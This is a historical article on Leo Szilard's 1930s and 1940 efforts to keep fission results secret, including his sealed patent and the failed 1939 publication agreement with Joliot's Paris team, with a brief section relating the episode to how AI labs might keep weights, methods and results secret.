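# Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy in fission research and its use as a case study in AI risk

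## Chain reactions, open publication and Szilard's first plans, to 1938

In 1939 and 1940 the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to withhold results suggesting that an atomic bomb was possible. The first attempt failed in April 1939, when a team in Paris decided to go on publishing. A second succeeded in the United States in the summer of 1940, before the government had made any rule about publication. Since the mid-2010s, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used the episode to consider whether scientists can voluntarily keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, and what they lose by trying.

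### Fission and the chain reaction

An atom's nucleus consists of positively charged protons and neutrons, which have no charge. A nucleus therefore does not repel a neutron, and even a slow one can enter it. When a heavy nucleus such as uranium absorbs a neutron, it may split into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Fission releases tens of millions of times as much energy as burning a carbon atom, along with a few neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, the result is a chain reaction.

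Whether the chain reaction continues depends first on how many neutrons each fission releases on average. For uranium the figure is about 2.5, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Some of these neutrons don't cause another fission, because they escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split.

Suppose 100 nuclei split, and each fission causes on average 1.1 more. The next generation has 110 fissions and the one after that 121. The tenth has about 259, and the fiftieth nearly 12,000. If each fission causes only 0.9 more, the 100 become 90, then 81, and about 35 by the tenth generation. By the fiftieth the reaction is over. To sustain itself, a reaction needs each fission to cause an average of at least one more. If each fission releases 2.5 neutrons, 40 per cent of them must split another nucleus, since 0.4 × 2.5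 = 1. If it releases 1.5, two thirds must do so, which is much harder to achieve, and if it releases fewer than one, no arrangement of material could work. At the start of 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each fission released, so physicists were very keen to measure the number, and Szilard was very keen to keep the answer out of print.

Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for a chain reaction. A moderator is a material that slows neutrons down as they bounce off its light nuclei. It must also absorb few of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many to work with natural uranium. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs very few, and so does graphite, a form of carbon, if it is pure enough. In 1939 nobody had yet established that graphite would work.

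Natural uranium is mainly a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. More than 99 per cent is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs slow neutrons without splitting. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which slow neutrons do split. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it decays over a few days into plutonium, an element almost absent from nature. Byers (2002) notes in *Fermi and Szilard* that plutonium-239 fissions as uranium-235 does, and a reactor of uranium and graphite makes it in relatively large quantities.

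A bomb needs concentrated uranium-235 or plutonium. Early in 1939 no one had given serious thought to obtaining either, and physicists who tried to imagine an atomic bomb pictured tons of natural uranium. Weart points out that, on that assumption, the colleagues who told Szilard a bomb was many years off, if possible at all, were entirely right. No single secret revealed how to build the weapon. Weart's partial list of the discoveries behind it has nine from between 1934 and 1940, of which physicists published five and withheld four.

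### Publication and priority in the 1930s

Nuclear physicists of the time worked in a small number of laboratories and announced their results in short letters to journals, mainly *Nature* in Britain, the *Physical Review* in the United States and *Naturwissenschaften* in Germany. Anyone with access to a library could read them, whether in Berlin or New York. A good letter gave readers enough detail to repeat the experiment and start on the next one.

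Physicists normally published to secure priority, the recognition that goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Szilard's own career shows how much this recognition could help. In the summer of 1934 he was a refugee in London without a post. He asked the head of physics at St Bartholomew's Hospital whether he could use the hospital's radium while the staff were on holiday. The head of physics agreed, provided Szilard worked with someone from the hospital, so he spent two months on experiments with a young physicist there named T. A. Chalmers. They showed that gamma rays from radium knock neutrons out of beryllium, and they found a chemical way to separate atoms that neutrons had made radioactive from the unchanged atoms around them. *Nature* printed both results before the end of September. An international conference in London discussed them that autumn, and within six months Oxford had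 offered Szilard a fellowship. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that Oxford now regarded him as a nuclear physicist, though Cambridge still did not.

Publishing first helped laboratories secure funding. In 1939 the Paris team worried that it would struggle to pay for its work on nuclear power if others published first. Young physicists had the most to lose from withholding papers, as Szilard came to see. When he later pressed an American government committee to act on secrecy, he proposed extra pay for physicists who had not yet made a name and who agreed to hold back a paper.

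Scientists already kept some secrets. Careful experimenters said little about unfinished work, to prevent garbled versions from spreading and rivals from using a hint to reach the next result first. Weart distinguishes this old habit, which protected priority and ended at publication, from what Szilard had in mind. Szilard wanted scientists to give up publication itself, perhaps for years, with no assurance that they would ever get credit.

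Physicists objected to secrecy partly out of self-interest, but also because they believed that open criticism was how a field found its mistakes. Weart writes that even the British scientists who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries thought secrecy would both slow science down and pervert it. Szilard himself benefited from such a correction. For a time his favourite candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium, because the published atomic masses implied that its nucleus was heavy enough to fall apart and release a neutron. It was not heavy enough, because the published mass of helium was wrong. The physicist Hans Bethe later found the error, which Szilard called "a very important discovery for all of us".

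### The idea of 1933

Szilard was teaching at the University of Berlin when Hitler took office in January 1933. He kept two packed suitcases in his room, and around the beginning of April he took a nearly empty train to Vienna. The next day, he recalled, the same train was overcrowded, and the Nazis stopped it at the frontier and interrogated everyone on board. He concluded that a person could succeed by being one day earlier than other people, without being much cleverer. In Vienna and then in London, he went from one acquaintance to the next and helped bring about the Academic Assistance Council, a committee that found posts for dismissed scholars. He later campaigned for secrecy in much the same way, acting early and through personal contacts, with no official standing.

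The year before, he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. He took it for fiction and thought no more about it. Then in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transmutation of atoms as a source of power was talking "the merest moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in the newspapers and thought about it as he walked around London. By his account, he had stopped at a red light on Southampton Row, and as it changed it occurred to him that a neutron might be able to split some element that would release two neutrons for every one it absorbed. A large enough mass of such an element could sustain a chain reaction, with each split causing up to two more.

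Szilard's story about the traffic light comes from tapes his wife recorded in about 1960, more than 25 years later, and his memory is the only evidence for the exact moment. He certainly had the idea early, since he was filing patents on it within months.

Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. Early in 1934 Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie announced in Paris that they had made ordinary atoms radioactive by bombarding them with alpha particles, and Szilard saw that he could use this discovery in his search. He considered testing all ninety-two known elements one by one, but decided that the task was too boring to do himself and looked for money to hire somebody. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann understood the proposal and tried to raise £2,000 for it, but failed. P. M. S. Blackett, a physicist at the University of London, told Szilard that he would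 have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia.

By then, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was already bombarding uranium with neutrons and splitting some of the nuclei without knowing it. Until the end of 1938, physicists expected a neutron to chip a particle or two off a nucleus, and they interpreted the radioactive products accordingly. A systematic search might conceivably have led Szilard to uranium several years early. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts that Szilard was suited to carrying it out, since he was better with ideas than with experiments.

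### The secret patent

Szilard filed the first of several British patent applications on 12 March 1934. These eventually led to two patents. One covered the making of radioactive elements with neutrons, and the Patent Office issued it openly in December 1935. The other had the same title, *Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements*, but it covered the chain reaction, and Szilard wanted it kept secret. Patents were normally made public, but Section 30 of the Patents and Designs Act of 1907 allowed an inventor to assign a patent of military interest to the government, which could then keep it secret. Szilard asked for no payment. He explained in 1957 that he had wanted secrecy because he was convinced that a working chain reaction could set off violent explosions.

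On 27 September 1935 Szilard went to the War Office's Research Department at Woolwich and explained his ideas to its Director of Radiological Research. Eleven days later Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, wrote that the department stood by its earlier decision and saw no reason to keep his patent specification secret. But Szilard told the British authorities that there was a small but real possibility of making bombs many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones, and in 1936 the Admiralty had the patent sealed. The patent remained sealed until September 1949. The Ministry of Supply (1949) had told Szilard that June that it saw no reason to keep the restrictions.

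This document is the source of the popular story that Szilard patented the atomic bomb eleven years before anyone built one. The story has some basis, because two of his ideas were correct. His provisional application of 1934 had a passage on chain reactions in which ordinary neutrons form every link, and he named uranium and thorium as examples of elements that might support one. He also worked out that such a reaction has a critical size, because in a small lump too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain stops.

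Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, nevertheless calls the patent speculative and "entirely theoretical", and says that the British government was right to be sceptical. He explained his reasons at more length to Katja Grace in 2014, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Szilard had claimed that a chain reaction could follow if one neutron could trigger a nuclear process that released more than one. Nobody knew of such a process in 1934, and Szilard did not foresee fission. He imagined something closer to artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes a stable atom unstable and the atom then emits another neutron, or perhaps two.

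Much of the specification concerned particles that physicists had never observed, such as double and quadruple neutrons. In one scheme, a carbon nucleus absorbs a double neutron and releases a single one, then a beryllium nucleus absorbs the single neutron and releases a double. Even if such particles lasted long enough and none were lost, each round would cause only one more, so the reaction could never grow. Wellerstein adds that reactions of this sort would yield little or no energy, and that Szilard had no experiments to support any of it. Szilard chose uranium and thorium because they emit alpha particles, but so do many elements that cannot sustain a chain reaction.

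Wellerstein's reading is persuasive about what a reasonable person could have thought in 1934. An official or physicist reading the specification could not have told which two or three sentences were correct. Wellerstein describes Szilard as half crank and half visionary, and suggests that a visionary may just be a crank who later turns out to be correct. But he allows that the years of thinking were not wasted, since nobody was better prepared to see what might follow from fission when news of it came.

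It is also unclear what Szilard meant the patent to achieve. His own statements, in 1957 and on the tapes, are about keeping the idea from the public. Wellerstein thinks he was mainly trying to interest the authorities, since military and technical staff would have to look closely at an application for a secret patent and might then pay for research. Wellerstein does not believe Szilard expected a patent to stop the Germans. The visit to Woolwich fits either account, since an officer had to see some merit in the idea before the government would agree to keep it secret. By the spring of 1936, Szilard had another use for his patents in mind. He asked Rutherford and the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft whether a few senior scientists might take charge of them as disinterested trustees and so gain some influence over a dangerous industry.

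Grace wrote up her research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's 2015 summary of her findings, *New report*, left open whether Szilard had wanted to keep nuclear technology secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and concluded that the patent "did neither". The text stayed under seal for thirteen years, but this kept little secret, because it contained almost nothing that a bomb-maker could have used, and the discoveries that did matter came from people who had never seen it. As for military attention, the Admiralty agreed to keep Szilard's secret but did not pay for any experiments.

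### The proposal of 1935

A patent could cover only what Szilard had thought of, so if other physicists were going to find the reaction, any secrecy would have to include them. In 1935 he told a British professor that his ideas could bring about an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first, and that something like a conspiracy of the scientists in the field would be necessary. He proposed a specific scheme to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford and later Winston Churchill's scientific adviser. Physicists would agree to share experimental results in the dangerous zone only with others who worked on nuclear physics in England, America and perhaps one or two more countries.

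Unlike plain silence, the scheme let those inside the circle keep reading and correcting one another's work, so research could continue. It also required no law and no government. But it depended on every member keeping to it, because one published letter would give the result to the whole world. Szilard also offered nothing to make up for the lost priority, at least in the version Weart describes. He and his friends did not propose until 1939 that authors still send their papers to journals, which would record the date and delay the printing. Nobody could have said in 1935 where the dangerous zone lay, because nobody knew which reaction to worry about.

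Szilard wrote to Lindemann that many people would think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists were indeed unreceptive. They thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard was then considering. They also suspected him of wanting to make money, because he was taking out patents, which went against the British tradition of disinterested science. The idea of secrecy was foreign to them as well.

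Szilard kept to the scheme on his own for a while. In January 1936 he made observations that seemed to him to point to a neutron with four times the usual mass. He thought the implications would be frightening if such a particle existed, and in May he told Cockcroft that he had felt it might be better not to publish. He offered to discuss the matter privately with a few physicists at Cambridge, and admitted that he might be taking an exaggerated view. The heavy neutron did not exist, so the first result he is known to have withheld for safety's sake was a mistake. The mistake did no harm, but it was the kind that defenders of open publication had in mind, because a letter to *Nature* would have exposed it to the scrutiny of other nuclear physicists.

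By the end of 1938 Szilard had moved to the United States and tested indium, one of his last candidates, at Rochester, New York. It did not work either. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty that it might as well withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard of it in January from his friend Eugene Wigner, a physicist at Princeton, and on the 26th he telegraphed London to have the patent reinstated.

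### What AI research could keep secret

Much of what an AI company might want to protect is in its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without understanding how its makers trained it, so keeping weights secret mostly means guarding machines against theft. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. An employee can reveal one in conversation, and a rival may discover it independently, much as groups in Paris and New York separately found the neutrons from fission in early 1939. A laboratory can also withhold a result, such as that a certain approach works or that a model has acquired a dangerous ability. Such news helps competitors even if the method stays secret, because they learn where to look. The physicists of 1939 had methods and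 results to withhold, but nothing that resembled weights. The result Szilard most wanted to protect was the number of neutrons per fission.

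## The attempted agreement among physicists, January to April 1939

When Wigner told him about fission, Szilard realised that the two fragments of a uranium nucleus would start out with more neutrons than nuclei of their charge normally hold, so they ought to throw some off. He wanted to talk to the two physicists most likely to have the same thought, Joliot in Paris and Fermi, who had left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife and had reached Columbia University in New York only weeks earlier. But Szilard got soaked in the rain at Princeton and spent a week or ten days in bed with a fever. By the time he recovered, Fermi had already talked about neutrons and chain reactions at a conference in Washington.

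A reporter from the Washington *Evening Star* dropped in on the conference, as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens describe in *Nuclear Fission* (1986), and on 28 January his paper reported the discovery of fission on its front page. The Associated Press then sent the story round the country. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, read it while having his hair cut and rushed out before the barber had finished. Szilard, however, remembered the conference as a private meeting. In his *Reminiscences*, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he said the cat was still mostly in the bag, though "its tail was sticking out".

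Others at Columbia had thought of secrecy too. On 27 January the physicist John Dunning, whose group had just measured the energy of fission, wrote in his notebook that they had "agreed to keep it rigorously quiet" because of what atomic energy could mean internationally. But Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already announced the discovery of fission in Washington the day before. Nobody had yet shown that fission released neutrons, though, and Szilard hoped to keep any such finding secret.

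### Fermi's refusal and the letter to Joliot

Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that fission very likely released neutrons, that these might lead to a bomb, and that the matter ought to stay secret. A few days later Rabi told Szilard that Fermi had said "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to find out why. Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him he put the chance at 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

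Fermi had thought about the danger. By one account he had roughly calculated the size of the hole that a kilogram of uranium would blow in Manhattan. But he expected fission to release too few neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard said later that both of them had wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

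At about this time, a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram to George Placzek, a physicist who had just come from Paris. It was from Joliot's colleague Hans Halban, who, as Szilard remembered it, wrote that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard concluded that Joliot was looking for neutrons from fission and keeping quiet about it. Weart points out that Joliot did not start on fission until after Placzek had left Paris, and that nobody knows what the telegram was about. Szilard had misinterpreted it, but by the time he acted on it, Joliot's group was working on fission.

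Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February, only so that Joliot would understand a later cable in the remote chance that Szilard needed to send one. A few people in New York, he wrote, were asking whether fission released neutrons. If it released more than one, a chain reaction would be possible, and this might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". They had discussed whether to stop publication on the subject in America and ask colleagues in England and France to do the same, but had reached no definite conclusion. Fermi was doing experiments and might be the first to get reliable results. Szilard said he would be glad to hear if Joliot got them sooner, and that the Americans would take Joliot's opinion very seriously if he thought certain things should not be published.

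In his letter to Joliot, Szilard described a discussion among colleagues and promised to cable if anything came of it, but he did not ask Joliot to withhold publication. He also assured Joliot that everyone had been discreet enough to keep these ideas out of the newspapers, though newspapers soon reported them. Szilard later remembered telling Joliot that he thought nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons, and Badash and colleagues likewise write that Joliot disregarded Szilard's plea for censorship.

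Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot too. He said he was trying to understand uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help in placing another Italian refugee. He did not mention secrecy. Joliot now knew that he had a strong competitor who gave no sign of wanting to withhold results. Neither Joliot nor his collaborators answered Szilard. When weeks went by without a cable, they assumed the Americans had dropped the idea. "We simply published", recalled Lew Kowarski, the third member of the team.

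### The experiments and the first French note

To detect the few neutrons that came from fission, a physicist had to distinguish them from the far greater number used to cause it. Szilard used radium and beryllium, as he had at St Bartholomew's Hospital, because together they gave off slow neutrons. Neutrons from fission would be fast, so any fast ones in the detector had to come from the uranium. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium, had the beryllium sent from England, and got permission to work at Columbia for three months. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn, who had built the detector, saw the fission neutrons after only an afternoon's work. Fermi's own experiment had been going badly because his source gave off fast neutrons. He borrowed Szilard's source and saw the fission neutrons too.

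The two groups estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March, as the groups were finishing their reports, German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The next day each group mailed a letter to the *Physical Review*, one by Szilard and Zinn and the other by Fermi, Herbert Anderson and H. B. Hanstein.

That weekend Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee physicist, met Fermi in Washington. Szilard and Teller wanted to keep the results secret. Fermi opposed this, but after a long discussion he said that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would go along with the majority. He agreed to have the journal hold the letters indefinitely.

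The agreement lasted a day or two at most, until they learned that the French had published. Accounts differ on when this first French note came out. Weart gives 16 March, the date of an American news release that summarised it. A footnote to Szilard's recollections gives 18 March, which is more likely to be the date of the issue because *Nature* was a weekly and the second French note appeared exactly five weeks later, on 22 April. The news service may have had the text early.

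Joliot, Halban and Kowarski reported that fission did release neutrons, but did not yet say how many. Fermi thought there was now nothing left to keep secret and that Columbia should publish everything. Szilard replied that the crucial number was still unpublished. He also argued that if the Americans persisted in secrecy, "Joliot would have to come around", because they could read Joliot's results in *Nature* while Joliot would not know theirs.

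This was a reasonable point about information, but Joliot had other concerns too. If only the French published, they would miss some American data but get the credit for every result they reached first. They were already working on the number and did not need Columbia's figure to measure it. The pressure would also have disappeared as soon as any American laboratory published. Fermi was not convinced. Szilard agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took his time deciding.

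### The terms of 31 March

Szilard used the delay to contact Halban. He, Teller and Wigner had been discussing the matter with Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist and close friend of Halban's. Weisskopf recalled that they were very afraid of the Nazis and knew the attempt was hopeless, but thought they had to try. On 31 March, Weisskopf and Szilard sent Halban a long telegram under Weisskopf's name, the cable Szilard had promised eight weeks before.

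They told Halban that several physicists had sent papers on the same subject to the *Physical Review* before the French note came out, and had agreed to delay publication for the reasons in Szilard's letter. They asked whether Joliot would do the same until further notice. They proposed that authors keep submitting papers to journals as usual, so that the date of submission would establish priority. The journals would delay printing until it was certain that "no harmful consequences" were to be feared. Meanwhile, the authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

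Like the 1935 scheme, this one let physicists inside the circle keep checking each other's work, but they would now give up public recognition only temporarily. But it was hard to see how the delay would end. Weisskopf and Szilard did not say who would judge whether the danger had passed, and certainty that no harm would follow was a very high standard for results that might lead to a bomb. They also did not say what would happen if somebody broke the agreement. A member who withheld a paper would have a dated manuscript on file with an editor, while a rival outside the circle could publish the same result openly.

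Weisskopf sent a similar cable to Blackett, now in Manchester, asking whether *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* could help. He also told Blackett the reason, a "remote but not negligible chance of grave misuse in Europe". Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac, the Cambridge theorist, asking him to support Blackett. Wigner explained that the matter was rather urgent because the Americans were willing to cooperate but realised they might lose by doing so alone.

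### Who agreed

The scheme quickly won a good deal of support, though the commitments varied in strength. Weart reconstructed most of them from letters and interviews.

| Who | What they agreed to |
|---|---|
| Fermi, Szilard and their co-authors at Columbia | To hold back the two letters already at the *Physical Review*, until Pegram decided |
| Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, including Richard Roberts | To withhold future papers on the subject |
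| John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review* | To help, which meant that Szilard's circle could reach anyone who sent in work on fission neutrons |
| Maurice Goldhaber, University of Illinois | To keep secret the Columbia results that Szilard sent him |
| Blackett and Cockcroft in Britain | To support the plan; they expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate |
| Bohr | To go along with it despite his doubts, and to have his institute in Copenhagen wait |

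Tate mattered most among the Americans because nearly every important physics paper in the country passed through his office. Bohr's support mattered a great deal because of his standing, but he was slow to act. He drafted a letter asking his colleagues in Copenhagen not to publish any such work until they had cabled him the results and received his reply, but apparently did not post it straight away.

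Ernest Lawrence, the director of the laboratory at Berkeley, probably heard about the plan when he visited New York on 3 April, but there is no sign that he promised to take part. His laboratory was an active competitor. By early February he was writing to colleagues that Alvarez was looking for neutrons from fission, and his staff regularly asked Tate to print their papers within about two weeks.

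Pegram had not decided either. The organisers were therefore asking Joliot to match a commitment that Columbia itself might still withdraw.

### The objections of Fermi and Bohr

Fermi objected partly because of the physics. In January he thought a chain reaction unlikely, and by March, with about two neutrons per fission, he had grounds to think it would be difficult. But he also held that publication was basic to scientific morality, regardless of the number of neutrons. In Washington he deferred to a vote of two to one without changing his mind. Others at Columbia agreed with him that restricting publication would be futile and a bad break with custom. According to Rabi, everyone in the Columbia group except Szilard opposed withholding the papers. If so, Fermi deferred to a majority that existed only among the three men who had met in Washington.

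When Szilard, Wigner and Teller put the case for secrecy to Bohr one evening in Wigner's office in Princeton, he raised several objections. He doubted that fission could ever cause a devastating explosion. He had worked out that nearly all the fissions came from the rare isotope uranium-235, and on 16 April he told colleagues that separating enough of it was out of the question. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb", he said. He was right that the effort would be enormous, but the United States later undertook it, spending two billion dollars.

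Bohr also thought that military experts would obtain any truly important result whatever the physicists did, and that the subject was already public. By Teller's account, he insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Bohr had spent decades helping to build an international community of physicists who published all their results, favourable or not, so that anyone could read and correct them. Private circulation among four countries would have preserved some of this openness for physicists in those countries, but it would have divided the community along political lines, which he had always tried to prevent.

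Szilard could answer the argument from physics. In late March he wrote to Weisskopf that a bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane, but that a boat could probably carry it and the explosion might be powerful beyond imagination. He only had to show that the chance of such a weapon was too large to ignore, as Rabi had said of Fermi's 10 per cent. He had no comparable answer to someone who thought secrecy wrong in itself. Fermi and Bohr went along with the scheme anyway, so their principles did not cause its failure, but neither wrote to Joliot in support of it, which affected the outcome.

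### Why the French refused

The French cabled their answer around 5 April. They had received Szilard's letter but not the cable he had promised. They called the proposal of 31 March "very reasonable" but said it came "too late". They had learned the week before that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about Roberts's work. They said a letter would follow.

This rested on a misunderstanding. Roberts and his colleagues in Washington had seen neutrons emitted over some seconds after fission. These come from the decaying fragments of the split nucleus and are far too few to sustain a chain reaction by themselves. The French had found the neutrons emitted in fission itself. In the February release Robert Potter, a science writer who kept in touch with the Columbia physicists, had put the possibility of an explosive chain reaction in his headline. He noted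 that Roberts's neutrons might not be enough for one, but he also quoted Fermi as saying the possibility was certainly there. Then on 16 March Science Service wrongly reported the French discovery as a confirmation of what the Washington group had already announced. Joliot's team very likely saw this report, and would have concluded from it that the secret was out and that they were not getting the credit.

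Szilard replied on Weisskopf's behalf. He explained that Roberts's paper was about delayed neutrons and harmless, and that Tuve's group had since promised to cooperate. The Americans had so far delayed their own papers because of possible misuse in Europe. Szilard asked whether Joliot wanted to do the same or thought they should now publish everything. He did not mention the British. Joliot cabled back that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now.

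The dates of these last cables are slightly uncertain. In Szilard's files, the copies of the first French reply and his answer are both dated 5 April. Weart puts the answer a day after the reply, and elsewhere dates the final exchange to 7 April. The file copy of Joliot's last cable is undated. The whole exchange took at most three days.

Smyth wrote in the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, that Joliot had refused apparently because of one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined. This fits the first cable but can hardly be the full explanation, since Szilard corrected the mistake at once and Joliot still refused. Weart, drawing on the French team's later recollections, found several other reasons, which would have held even if Science Service had reported the story correctly.

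The French did not believe that everyone would keep to the agreement. Nothing like it had been tried before, and as far as they knew its only sponsors were Szilard and Weisskopf, two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. Weart thinks that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made it more plausible. The only letter they had from Fermi gave them reason to doubt it. Szilard could reply that the Columbia papers were being held back and that the Washington group had promised to cooperate. But the French had only his word for this, and they stood to lose a great deal if he was wrong.

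Joliot's team also had a financial reason to publish. It saw nuclear power for industry as a much nearer prospect than a weapon, and feared that it would not get the funds to develop nuclear power unless it published first. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018), Weart describes French scientists' constant struggle for support in the 1930s, when governments kept cutting research budgets and Joliot himself had only just managed to stay in science. The team later took out patents and offered to share them with the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo, in exchange for uranium. The dates on manuscripts would have protected the French claim to priority among physicists but done little to impress a ministry or a mining company, and Szilard does not seem to have offered anything else in 1939 that would have helped.

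Like Fermi and Bohr, the French thought that an atomic bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They were as alarmed by Hitler as Weisskopf was, but saw no reason to accept a definite loss in 1939 to prevent something so distant. Joliot also believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy in principle.

They also doubted that secrecy would work. They thought manuscripts passing between laboratories in four countries would eventually reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists must already know that chain reactions were important. Szilard's known replies do not address leaks. He could have said that a leaked manuscript would reach fewer people, and later, than a published letter, but this would have shown only that secrecy could delay the spread of the results.

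Joliot explained himself in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that the request had made him very embarrassed, since he was certainly among the first to understand Szilard's reasons. But he said that people Szilard had not been able to warn were also working on the question, and that newspapers and scientific journals in France and abroad were already explaining clearly what fission could mean for energy. He said these were his only reasons. He supported an agreement in principle, but said it would work only if it included every laboratory that might take up the subject.

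In his April 1939 letter, Joliot said that he accepted the principle, but his colleagues later remembered that he had little sympathy with it. The letter is the better evidence of what he was prepared to say at the time, but it doesn't rule out other motives, because few people would tell a colleague who was worried about bombs that they had also been thinking of their funding. Both accounts include his doubt that enough laboratories would join, and he had good reason for it. Weart says that when the first French note appeared, only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. But on 23 March, just days later, Cockcroft cabled Pegram from Cambridge with a measurement that implied more than one new neutron for every neutron absorbed. Berkeley was looking as well. The scheme deliberately excluded Germany, and nobody had asked the Soviet physicists.

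Szilard did not reply until 5 July. He regretted that it had not been possible to arrange a policy everyone would accept. But as far as he could see, nobody had yet raised "the really dangerous questions", and it might still be possible to stop certain kinds of publication later, as a second line of defence.

### Pegram's decision and the second French paper

After Joliot's last cable, Pegram decided that Columbia should publish. Weart writes that Pegram thought any attempt at secrecy was hopeless and did not know how much progress Szilard and his friends had made with everybody except the French. Pegram gave Szilard another reason. Rabi had been to Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia experiments, and concluded that the results were already common knowledge and there was no point in hiding them. But Goldhaber knew because Szilard had written to him. He had promised to keep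 quiet, and had talked to Rabi only because Rabi belonged to Columbia. Rabi was also worried that Szilard would make his own position at Columbia impossible if he held out alone.

The two explanations are compatible, and Pegram was poorly informed in both. The scheme depended on private letters and conversations, so he could not easily see who had joined, even though the decision was his. When he found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results, he could not tell whether they had leaked or had been shared as the agreement intended. Even with better information, he might well have decided the same way, since he would have had to hold back his own department's work while physicists in Paris published theirs.

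Szilard gave in and cabled Joliot that Columbia would publish too. Both Columbia letters appeared in the *Physical Review* on 15 April. The campaign had delayed Szilard's letter with Zinn by two weeks. On 28 March Madeline Mitchell, the publications manager at the American Institute of Physics, had written to Szilard that it would move from the 1 April issue to the 15 April issue. The publisher therefore had a new date for at least one of the papers three days before Weisskopf told Halban that they were on hold. Either the request for an indefinite delay had not reached Mitchell, or her office had simply moved the letter to the next issue.

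The French had meanwhile finished their next paper and sent it to *Nature* on 7 April. Joliot enclosed a copy with his letter to Szilard, apologising that it was too late to add a reference to Szilard's work. The paper came out on 22 April and contained the figure that Szilard had most wanted to keep secret. Joliot, Halban and Kowarski estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons.

The estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission was too high. The true figure is about 2.5, so the mistake made a chain reaction look easier than it was. If each fission released two neutrons, as the Columbia groups had estimated, half of them would have to split another nucleus to keep the reaction going, but with 3.5, fewer than three in ten would be enough. Many physicists who had doubted that uranium could sustain a chain reaction now took the idea seriously, and within days some of them were writing to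 the governments of Germany and Britain.

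## The papers withheld in 1940 and the physicists' review committee

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission and other subjects of possible military interest. Joliot's group, which had refused to hold back a paper in April, stopped too. Journals in the United States, the Soviet Union and the other neutral countries kept publishing fission research. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, almost a hundred articles on fission had appeared around the world by early October.

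The 1939 attempt at secrecy ended because Fermi and Pegram saw no point in withholding results that Joliot's group in Paris would publish anyway. The war removed that argument for American physicists. An American who withheld a paper in 1940 no longer risked losing priority to Joliot, but might still lose it to a colleague at Berkeley or to a Soviet physicist.

### An appeal to the government

In the summer of 1939 Szilard and Wigner went to see Albert Einstein, and that autumn the economist Alexander Sachs took a letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one officer each from the Army and Navy. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the committee met on 21 October and recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide to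 measure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The first money, $6,000, came the following February.

Szilard hoped that the committee would also deal with secrecy, and he brought Briggs a revised scheme. In 1939 he had offered authors only a date on their manuscripts. Now he wrote that a physicist who had not yet made a name should not have to make the sacrifice of withholding a paper "without being offered some compensation". He suggested adding to the physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund. Weart presumes that Szilard was answering objections from the younger men at Columbia.

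Szilard's proposal recognised that secrecy harms some people's careers much more than others'. Fermi already had a Nobel Prize and could wait for credit, but a young physicist looking for a job could not. Extra salary would have made up for some lost income, but not for a job lost to somebody with more publications. There was also no body to decide which unpublished papers deserved the money. The committee Szilard was asking had needed four months to find $6,000, and nothing in Weart's account suggests that anyone ever set up the fund.

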